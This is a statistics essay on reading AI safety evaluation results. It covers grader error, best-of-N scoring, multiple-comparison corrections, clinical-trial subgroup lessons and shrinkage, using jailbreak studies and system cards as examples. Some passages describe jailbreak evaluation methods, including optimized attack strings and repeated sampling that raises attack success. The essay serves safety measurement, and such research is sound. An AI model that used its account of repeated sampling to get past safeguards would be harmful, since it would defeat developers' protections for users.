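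The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by a J below 1 magnifies every error. With 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, J is 0.4, and one more flag in 20 cases raises the corrected rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, including the uncertainty about the grader. Write *f* for the flagged share, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, and *a* and *b* for the numbers of acceptable and failed responses in the calibration set. The variance is approximately

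[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*a* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*b*] / J²

Suppose people labelled 100 acceptable responses and 100 failures. If the grader flagged six of 20 attempts, the corrected rate would be 29%, with a 95% margin of about 24 points. For a category with 2,000 attempts and a corrected rate of 5%, the margin would still be about 5 points, and unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 4.8. Labelling 1,000 acceptable responses instead of 100 would reduce it to about 2.2 points. When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into acceptable responses.

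Clustering and grading error can occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both in a study of reviews of scientific papers. Its grader had a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The study resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and applied the correction to each result. A developer could do the same by resampling whole scenarios instead of papers.

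### Errors that differ by category

Grading errors are more misleading when the grader is less accurate in some categories than in others. If its error rates were the same everywhere, categories with higher true failure rates would still have higher reported rates on average. But suppose two categories both have a true failure rate of 5%, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% in both. If its specificity is 98% in one and 80% in the other, the reported rates will settle at about 6% and 24%. More attempts will narrow the intervals around these wrong values and make the false difference look more certain.

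This kind of error could explain the worst cell in the invented table. If the true rate for illegal drugs were 10%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 77% specificity in that category would flag about 30% of attempts. Harm-reduction advice with procedural detail could plausibly cause such false alarms.

Real graders' error rates vary by topic. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to the same outputs. To attack Llama-2 and Llama-3, two older open models, they sent each one 520 harmful requests, with a computer-optimised string of characters added to every request. One author labelled all 1,040 responses and counted 48 successful attacks. The error rates below are calculated from the published counts of misses and false alarms.

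| Grader | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 97.3% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 98.0% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 99.4% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 95.5% | 78% |
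| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 98.4% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 98.8% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 97.6% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 99.2% | 17% |

The human labels show little difference between the models, but the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable. Both gaps came largely from errors on particular topics. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, 32 of which contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or other weapons. Breaking down OpenAI Moderation's results by category would have shown a weapons problem that the human labels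 did not support.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category. The cutoff also matters. On one five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% when counting scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when counting only the maximum. Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth, because a single person made them. The sensitivities were also estimated from only 48 successes.

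*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automated graders. It compared them with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the category of harm, and was often close to chance. But people labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged, so the sample left out the many easy refusals. The results are therefore good evidence that graders struggle with disputed cases, but a poor guide to their accuracy over a whole test. The paper also found requests on which the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so adding graders may not remove a shared error.

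Correcting for grader errors can make estimates less accurate if developers measure the grader's accuracy on one model and reuse that measurement for another. In a test on biology questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that one grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A shared correction in that subject ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. The same problem can arise when categories share a correction, and a small cell rarely has enough human labels for a correction of its own.

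The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a framework for separating such effects. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one regression to all the grades, with terms for the grader, the model under test and the individual question. For yes-or-no grades, a simple version is

log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader + model + question + (grader × question)

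The grader term shows whether a grader is stricter than others overall, and the grader × question term shows whether that grader is unusually strict on particular questions. A grader × model term can detect favouritism towards models from the grader's own family. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of probable values for each term.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which looked like random disagreement. When they removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement was systematic. For a safety table, a grader × category term would estimate the errors that create false patterns. Estimating this term requires human grades in every category, because automated grades alone cannot reveal an error that all the automated graders share.

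### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the reported rates must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

An earlier study with only ten prompts per category reported an attack success rate above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite this as an example of invalid measurement. They read the ten prompts and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety, however many times a tester runs them.

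Two systems with the same true attack success rate can have different reported rates even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In another example, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second, the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

Conceptual coherence often fails because of best-of-several scoring, which counts an attack as successful if any of several attempts at the same request succeeds. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 and 31% for an established one, but the first rate was based on 392 responses per request and the second on only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

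To test how much repetition alone raises the success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, but the two studies used different graders.

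The effect of repetition depends on how failures are spread across requests, which also determines ρ. Suppose the average failure rate per attempt is 10%. If every request has that rate, 65% of requests will produce at least one failure in ten attempts. If one request in ten always fails and the others never do, the figure stays at 10%. A Beta distribution of rates with ρ at 0.5 gives 26%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this kind of distribution to predict attack success rates over many attempts from a smaller test. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. They also found that rankings can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with a single attempt but better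 with 15.

Best-of-several rates are still useful, because real attackers can try again. But a category tested with ten tries per request will look worse than one tested with a single try, even if the model behaves the same way in both.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a model never fails but each response has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged by the grader, the best-of-ten success rate will be 40%, and the best-of-50 rate 92%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

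## Could chance alone have produced the worst-looking category?

Chance alone could plausibly have produced the 30% for illegal drugs. The p-value of 1.1% applies to a category chosen in advance, but the invented table gave chance ten opportunities to produce such a result. If all ten categories truly failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that at least one would have six or more failures is

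1 − (1 − 0.01125)^10 = 0.107

About one table in nine would therefore contain a category this bad. In the earlier example, repeated requests raised the probability for a single category to 8%, and at that probability more than half of all tables would contain one.

A chi-square test checks the whole table at once. It adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected failures, each divided by the variance expected from chance. With two expected failures per category and a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8, the sum is

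(16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 1.8 = 13.3

The 16 comes from illegal drugs, the 4 from biological weapons and the 1s from the categories with one or three failures. The sum has nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories, because the 10% average is estimated from the same data. The p-value is about 0.15. It is only approximate with so few expected failures, but it gives no strong reason to think the ten categories differ.

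### Why small cells fill both ends of a ranking

The standard error of an average of *n* observations is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, credits this formula to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and describes several serious mistakes by people who did not know it. In the United States, the counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are both mostly rural, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. Both groups have small populations, so a single death can move a county from one end of the ranking to the other.

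Wainer also checked the claim that small schools teach better, which had helped attract large grants from the Gates Foundation and others. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade reading scores, six of the 50 highest-scoring were also among the 50 smallest, four times as many as expected. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring were among the 50 smallest too. Across all the schools, size made almost no difference to the average score.

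Safety tables have the same problem when their categories have different numbers of attempts. If two categories both truly fail 10% of the time, one with 500 attempts will usually show a rate between 7% and 13%. One with 20 attempts has about a one-in-four chance of showing either no failures or a rate of at least 20%. Ranking the categories by failure rate will therefore tend to put those with the fewest attempts at the top and bottom.

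Even when every category has the same number of test cases, the worst one's observed failure rate is, on average, higher than its true rate. If all ten invented categories truly failed 10% of the time, the worst would have 4.2 failures on average, a rate of 21%. The best would have 0.3, and 73% of tables would include at least one category with no failures, so the lack of failures on biological weapons is unremarkable.

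Chance can make a useless mitigation appear to work. A developer who picks the worst category, makes an ineffective change and retests the category should expect its rate to fall from 21% to 10%. The overstatement of the worst category's rate is smaller when the categories' true rates differ, but it doesn't disappear, because bad luck makes a category more likely to have the highest measured rate.

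### Three corrections

Multiple-comparison corrections make it harder to flag any one category when a tester examines many. They start with a p-value for each category, which here is the probability of seeing at least the observed number of failures if the true failure rate is 10%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With ten categories and a 5% level, a category needs a p-value of 0.5% or less to be flagged. This works because the probability of at least one false flag can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, and ten times 0.5% is 5%. The limit holds even if the categories' results are related. Equivalently, each p-value can be multiplied by ten and compared with 5%, which gives 11% for illegal drugs.

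*Letting Go of Multiplicity Control* (2021) describes Holm's method, which ranks the *T* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *t* with α/(*T* − *t* + 1), where α is the error rate. The first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, and each later one is higher. With ten categories and an error rate of 5%, for example, the second threshold is 5%/9. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags only the categories before it.

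The Benjamini-Hochberg method starts with the largest p-value instead. It compares that p-value with α, the next largest with α(*T* − 1)/*T*, and so on down to α/*T* for the smallest. The tester stops at the first p-value below its threshold and flags that category and every category with a smaller p-value.

| Category | Rank | p-value | Bonferroni, 5% | Holm, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 20% |
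|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal drugs | 1 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Sexual content | 2 | 32% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% | 4% |
| Fraud, extremism, surveillance, election manipulation | 3–6 | 61% | 0.5% | 0.6%–1% | 1.5%–3% | 6%–12% |
| Cyberattack, self-harm, hate | 7–9 | 88% | 0.5% | 1.3%–2.5% | 3.5%–4.5% | 14%–18% |
| Biological weapons | 10 | 100% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

None of the three methods flags illegal drugs at the 5% level. Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% does, because the p-value of 1.1% is below the 2% threshold. A seventh failure would have lowered the p-value to 0.24%, below every threshold in the first row.

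Bonferroni and Holm limit the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false flag anywhere in the table. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer categories, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged categories with no real effect. With that limit set at 20%, a developer who used the method on many tables could expect at most a fifth of the flags to be false on average. This doesn't mean that the flag on illegal drugs has a 20% chance of being false. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

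The p-values above were calculated as if the overall failure rate were known to be 10%, but illegal drugs contributed six of the 20 failures used to estimate that rate. It is fairer to compare the six failures in 20 attempts for illegal drugs with the 14 in 180 for the other nine categories. The one-sided p-value is then 0.7%, or 7% after Bonferroni correction. The category still isn't significant at 5% after correction, but Benjamini-Hochberg would flag it at a 10% false discovery rate.

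### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected all such adjustments in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that reducing false alarms this way means missing more real effects. Routine adjustment also assumes that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. Rothman called this assumption the universal null hypothesis and objected that empirical research starts from the opposite premise, that nature follows regular laws.

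*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests were run. On this view, it is odd that six failures on illegal drugs would be significant if the developer had tested only that category, but not if it had also tested nine others. The paper compares the Bonferroni method to telling a doctor who ordered 20 laboratory tests that some results are abnormal, without saying which. *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data* (Savitz and Olshan, 1995) likewise objects to doubting a finding because of its context rather than because of the methods that produced it.

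Frane replies that the laboratory comparison describes a single overall test, such as the chi-square test above. The Bonferroni method tests each category separately, and its error guarantee holds even when some categories truly differ. A developer can therefore use it without assuming that all ten true rates are equal, which answers Rothman's objection to the universal null hypothesis.

Rothman's point about missed effects is harder to answer. The table below compares three rules for the invented test. The last column assumes that one category's true failure rate is 30% and that no other category stands out.

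| Rule | Failures needed in 20 | Chance of any false flag if all ten rates are 10% | Chance of flagging a true rate of 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction, 5% | 5 | 36% | 76% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 20% | 6 | 11% | 58% |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 7 | 2% | 39% |

In most tests, a developer using Bonferroni would miss a category that fails three times as often as expected. That miss is much worse than a false alarm if the category is biological weapons and a false alarm only leads to another round of testing. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) ties the need for adjustment to confirmatory studies, which draw one final conclusion from several tests. A safety team deciding where to look next could reasonably skip the correction, but a developer publishing a claim that a category has worsened needs either the correction or new data.

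Some statisticians prefer to estimate the rates for all categories in one hierarchical model, and argue that this largely removes the multiple comparisons problem. Whichever method a developer uses, the reader needs to know how many comparisons the developer made.

### Comparisons that readers can't see

A correction only covers the tests that someone counts. If all the true rates are the same and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in *m* tests is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. At the 5% level, that is 64% for 20 tests. Testing each of Anthropic's 112 combinations of policy area and language separately would produce about 5.6 false flags on average. A reader who sees only one striking result, for one language in one policy area, can't tell how many other combinations the company examined.

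Testing more model versions also increases the number of comparisons. A reader who scans OpenAI's August table for the largest drop is choosing among 120 pairs of cells, 15 in each category. Testers may also split results by attack type, system prompt and conversation length. Splitting each of ten categories into five attack types lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.5% to 0.1% and leaves each cell with a fifth of the attempts.

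Researchers can also choose which tests belong together. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists this freedom among the reasons why false-positive rates in practice differ from the nominal 5%. In the invented table, a developer could group fraud, extremism, illegal drugs and surveillance into a separate family called illicit behaviour. With the same data, the corrected p-value for illegal drugs would then be significant at 4.5%, because Bonferroni would multiply the original p-value by four instead of ten.

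Redrawing the categories has a similar effect. If the developer merged illegal drugs with fraud, the new category would have eight failures in 40 attempts and a p-value of 4.2%, up from 1.1%. Merging illegal drugs with biological weapons instead would raise the p-value to 21%. There might be a good reason for either merger, but a developer who chooses the categories after seeing the results can make a bad category appear or disappear.

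OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) merges the harassment category into hate to remove overlaps and renames violence as gore. The new hate row shows an apparently clear improvement, from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5, but it may compare models on two different definitions. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to those in the GPT-5.5 card, where hate was still separate from harassment.

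### OpenAI's test of category changes

The July card is unusually explicit about how OpenAI decided which category changes were real. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new last response. An automatic grader labelled these responses for disallowed content. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the two simulations, so that quirks of the simulation would affect both sides. This comparison doesn't measure how well such simulations predict real use.

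For each category, OpenAI used a two-sided Fisher's exact test at a significance level of 0.1, "without correcting for multiple comparisons". The test holds the total number of violations fixed and calculates the probability of each way of dividing them between the two models, assuming that the models have the same true rate. The p-value is the combined probability of all divisions that are no more likely than the observed one.

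Two categories passed. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental-health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called the relative increase in sexual content notable but said the absolute rate remained low and did not materially change the model's overall risk.

The card's text doesn't give the number of categories tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's research paper on the method, tracks 11 categories of disallowed content, including separate ones for harassment and mental health. If the card used the same 11 and nothing had changed in any of them, independent tests at exactly the 10% level would produce 1.1 false flags on average, with a 69% chance of at least one and a 30% chance of two or more. Two flags are therefore weak evidence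 that anything changed.

The real number of false flags should be lower, because Fisher's test is conservative when counts are small. Suppose two simulations of equal size contain four violations between them. A four-to-zero split, the most extreme possible, has a two-sided p-value of 12.5%, so the test can't flag that category. With five violations, only a five-to-zero split is flagged, and it occurs 6.3% of the time by chance. With six, the false-flag rate is 3.1%. The rate gets closer to 10% as the counts grow, reaching about 9% with 100 violations. If the average rate across the 11 categories were 5%, the expected number of false flags would be 0.55, and the chance of two or more would be 10%.

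That strengthens the case for the two flagged changes only slightly. Both categories are fairly common in this test, so their false-alarm rates were probably near 10%. OpenAI published neither the p-values nor the number of conversations for this comparison, so readers can't apply a correction. If each simulation had 100,000 conversations, sexual content violations would have risen from about 50 to 70, with a p-value of about 0.08, which would not be significant after correcting for 11 tests. With 300,000 conversations, they would have risen from 150 to 210, with a p-value of about 0.002, which would be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.

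OpenAI's significance level of 0.1 makes sense for a screen meant to catch possible problems before release, and readers can discount the results because OpenAI says it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The same threshold would flag the hypothetical rise from one failure to six on illegal drugs, which has a two-sided p-value of 0.09.

Williams and colleagues did correct for multiple comparisons when they wanted a guarantee. They asked how common a new kind of misbehavior could be without their audit noticing it, assuming the audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a total error of 5%, so they allotted 0.5% to each kind, as in a Bonferroni correction. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was 0.00286%, or about one response in 35,000.

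The July card's other category table uses deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI concludes from it that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore. All seven gore scores are multiples of 1/65, so the test set has at least 65 conversations. If it has exactly 65, GPT-5.5 gave 13 unsafe responses, Sol 19, the mid-sized Terra 26 and the small Luna 27. The two-sided p-values for the differences from GPT-5.5 are about 0.31 for Sol, 0.02 for Terra and 0.01 for Luna.

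Eight categories and three new models make 24 comparisons, and none of these p-values is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.2%. If the set had 130 conversations, the results for Terra and Luna would both be well below it. The three models' scores on gore all fell, which is some reason to take the drop seriously. But this is weaker evidence than three independent drops would be, because the models are closely related and were tested on the same conversations.

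The same table does not show the simulated rise in sexual content. Sol's safe-response rate in that category was 0.948, against 0.944 for GPT-5.5. This doesn't refute the simulation, because tests on difficult conversations can miss a problem that appears in ordinary ones.

OpenAI's other cards give two examples of a flagged category that did not clearly indicate more misbehavior. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a low hate score of 0.868 to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which do not break its policies. A multiple-comparison correction would not have found that. In its August update, OpenAI reported a statistically significant regression on self-harm in simulated conversations but saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It said it would investigate the disparity.

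### What clinical trials learned from subgroups

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because they often ask whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. In the ISIS-2 trial, published in *The Lancet* in 1988, investigators gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes. The investigators also divided the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, 11.1% died with aspirin and 10.2% without it. Among the rest, 9.0% died with aspirin and 12.1% without it. The investigators printed this result as a warning about subgroup analyses, because astrological sign has no plausible effect on whether aspirin works.

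Trial statisticians responded with a rule that researchers should compare subgroups directly, with an interaction test. It is not enough that an effect is significant in one subgroup and not in another. For two categories tested on an old and a new model, a simple version is

*z* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / √(*V*₁ + *V*₂)

Here *L* is the change in a category's log-odds of failure from the old model to the new one. *V* is the variance of *L*, which is approximately the sum of 1/count over the four counts (failures and safe responses for each model).

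Suppose an old and a new model each make 100 attempts in each of two categories. Failures rise from 10 to 22 in the first category and from 10 to 18 in the second. Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.15, which someone could misread as showing that only the first category got worse. The interaction test gives *z* = 0.42 and a p-value of 0.67, so there is no evidence that the two categories changed by different amounts. It may be better to conclude that the new model got somewhat worse in both.

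An interaction test does not correct for choosing the subgroups after seeing the data, so subgroups chosen that way also need a correction for multiple comparisons. For the ISIS-2 death rates, the test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for Gemini and Libra against the other ten star signs. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and a Bonferroni correction for all 66 raises the p-value to about 0.14, which is consistent with chance.

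Less caution is needed when the results all point the same way. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, describes a trial in which a drug reduced cardiovascular disease in each of 25 subgroups, and defends the investigators' decision not to correct for multiple comparisons. All 25 analyses addressed the same basic question and gave the same answer. A new model that did worse in all ten risk categories would be similar. If each category were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability of all ten moving in the same direction would be 1 in 512. That result would be good evidence of a general decline, but not that any one category had declined more than the rest.

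Published subgroup claims have a poor record. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) examined 117 claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 had support from a significant interaction test. Of those 46 analyses, researchers had planned 13 in advance and adjusted one for multiple testing. Later studies had tried to confirm just five of the 46, and none found a significant subgroup effect.

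Five attempts are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and some of the follow-up studies may have been too small to detect a real difference. The lack of attempts is at least as informative, and AI developers have less excuse for it. Repeating a clinical trial takes years and thousands of patients, whereas a developer can write new prompts for one category and run them on the same model. That second test covers only one category, chosen before the new results come in, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

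## Why does moving small-cell rates towards the average improve them, and when does it mislead?

Until a developer runs that second test, six failures in 20 attempts are the only evidence about the new model's failure rate on illegal drugs. The best estimate is probably below 30%, because the highest of ten observed rates tends to exceed its true rate. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each cell's estimate towards the average of similar cells, and it moves small cells further than large ones. This usually makes the table as a whole more accurate, but it can make the estimate worse for a category whose true failure rate is unusually high.

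### Stein's result

Observed rates vary more than true rates because sampling error adds variation. If the true rates have variance τ² and the sampling error has variance σ², the observed rates have variance τ² + σ². Multiplying each cell's distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + σ²) removes, on average, the part due to chance.

A tester doesn't know τ², but can estimate it from how widely the cells are spread. The statisticians James and Stein published a formula for this in 1961. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain it for *c* cells with independent, normally distributed measurements, scaled so that each has a variance of 1. With *X* for a cell's measurement and *g* for a guess made before seeing the data, the estimate for that cell is

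*g* + (1 − (*c* − 2)/*S*) × (*X* − *g*)

where *S* is the sum of (*X* − *g*)² over all the cells. The fraction (*c* − 2)/*S* estimates 1/(1 + τ²), the share of the variation that comes from chance.

If testers use the measurements unchanged, their expected total squared error is *c*. With three or more cells, the James-Stein estimator has a lower expected total for every possible set of true values. If the guess is exactly right for every cell, the expected total is 2. If the guess is far off, *S* is large and the estimates barely move, so the expected total is just below *c*. When *S* is smaller than *c* − 2, the multiplier would be negative. Efron and Morris recommend replacing it with zero, which moves every cell's estimate all the way to the guess.

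The result holds even when the cells are unrelated. Shrinking a jailbreak rate, a crop yield and a rainfall total together, after rescaling them, would still lower the expected total error. But the improvement would be tiny unless the true values happened to lie near the guess they were shrunk towards. Shrinkage is worthwhile in practice when the cells are similar enough for their average to be a good guess.

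### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested the method on the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. They used each player's average over his first 45 turns in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because an extreme player should be a hard case for shrinkage.

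They used the overall average, .265, as the guess. Estimating the guess from the same data changes *c* − 2 to *c* − 3 in the formula. They also transformed the batting averages so that every player's sampling error had a variance close to 1. The formula then shrank each player's distance from the overall average to 21% of its original size.

| Player | First 45 turns | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
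|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Across all 18 players, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on the transformed scale. The shrunken estimate was more accurate for 15 players and less accurate for three, including Clemente.

Clemente's result is consistent with Stein's theorem, which covers only the total error across cells. Efron and Morris point out that shrinkage can raise the expected squared error for a single cell to about *c*/4 times what it would otherwise be. The estimate for a cell far from the others can get worse even as the total error falls. Squared error also treats an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size as equally bad, but for a dangerous category the underestimate is probably the more serious mistake.

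### The beta-binomial estimate

The theorem assumes normal errors with equal variances, which is reasonable for players with about 12 hits each but not for categories with zero, one or two failures. For small counts, testers can use the beta-binomial model again, with categories in place of requests. The prior for their failure rates, Beta(α, β), has a density proportional to

*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1)

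For *k* failures in *n* attempts, the binomial probability is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β). Its mean is the shrunken estimate:

(*k* + α) / (*n* + α + β)

The prior therefore has the same effect as α + β extra attempts with α failures among them. The estimate is also a weighted average of the cell's observed rate and the prior mean, α/(α + β). The observed rate gets a weight of

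*w* = *n* / (*n* + α + β)

The uniform prior used earlier for single cells is Beta(1, 1), which adds only two attempts. Here, the ten categories themselves determine the prior. The method of moments chooses α and β so that the mean and variance of the model match those of the table. With *m* for the prior mean, the number of failures in a category has variance

*n* × *m*(1 − *m*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

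The term in brackets is the design effect, with each category as a cluster.

In the chi-square test of the invented table, the squared gaps added up to 24 and the variance expected from chance was 1.8. Dividing 24 by the nine degrees of freedom gives an observed variance of 2.67, which is 1.48 times the variance expected from chance. So ρ is 0.48/19, or about 0.025, and α + β is about 38. With a mean of 10%, α is about 3.8 and β is about 34.6.

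The prior thus counts for about 38 attempts against each category's own 20, and the observed rate gets a weight of 0.34.

| Categories | Observed rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biological weapons | 0% | 7% |
| Cyberattack, self-harm, hate | 5% | 8% |
| Fraud, extremism, surveillance, election manipulation | 10% | 10% |
| Sexual content | 15% | 12% |
| Illegal drugs | 30% | 17% |

Illegal drugs is still the worst category, but its estimate is now less than twice the average, down from three times the average. If the fitted prior were correct, shrinkage would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error in a category's rate from 6.6 percentage points to 3.9.

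The weight depends strongly on the number of attempts. The next table uses the same prior and shows the effect on an observed rate of 40% and on a result with no misbehavior.

| Attempts | Weight on own data | 40% observed becomes | 0% observed becomes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.12 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 20% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 27% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.93 | 38% | 0.7% |

When cells differ in size, shrinkage can also change their order. Efron and Morris used a version of shrinkage for unequal variances to estimate rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed prevalence had 29% more cases than expected for the ages of the people tested, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its excess to 3.5%, which put it twelfth. The second-ranked city had an excess of 21% and a standard error of only 4 points.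 Its excess fell only to 19%, which put it first.

### Ten cells give a poor estimate of the spread

The shrunken rates are less certain than they appear from the calculation, because ten categories are too few to estimate well how much true rates vary. Nine of the ten invented categories differ from one another by less than chance alone would produce on average. All of the estimated spread comes from the other one, illegal drugs, so changing its count changes the prior for every category.

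| Failures on illegal drugs | Prior's weight in attempts | Weight on own data | Observed rate | Shrunken rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | unlimited | 0 | 20% | 9% |
| 5 | 205 | 0.09 | 25% | 11% |
| 6 | 38 | 0.34 | 30% | 17% |
| 7 | 19 | 0.51 | 35% | 23% |

One failure more or less changes the observed rate by five points but the shrunken rate by about six. For this cell, the shrunken rate is therefore slightly noisier than the observed rate, even though shrinkage is meant to reduce noise.

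A rough 95% interval for the spread, based on the chi-square distribution, runs from zero to a spread so wide that the prior would count for only about four attempts. The shrunken rate for illegal drugs could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 27%. The rate also depends on the fitting method. The James-Stein formula, applied directly to the counts, would keep 0.475 of each category's distance from the average and put illegal drugs at 19.5%.

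With four failures on illegal drugs, the ten counts vary less than chance would predict, so the method of moments sets the spread between categories to zero and every category gets the same estimate, 9%. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) give formulas for the normal version of the model in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*. When the spread is zero in those formulas, each unit's posterior mean equals the shrinkage target and its posterior variance is zero. Taken literally, this would make the developer certain, from 20 attempts per category, that all ten categories fail at exactly the same rate.

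An estimated spread of zero is weak evidence that the categories have similar true rates. If those rates varied as much as the original fit implies, about three in ten tables of this size would still give an estimate of zero.

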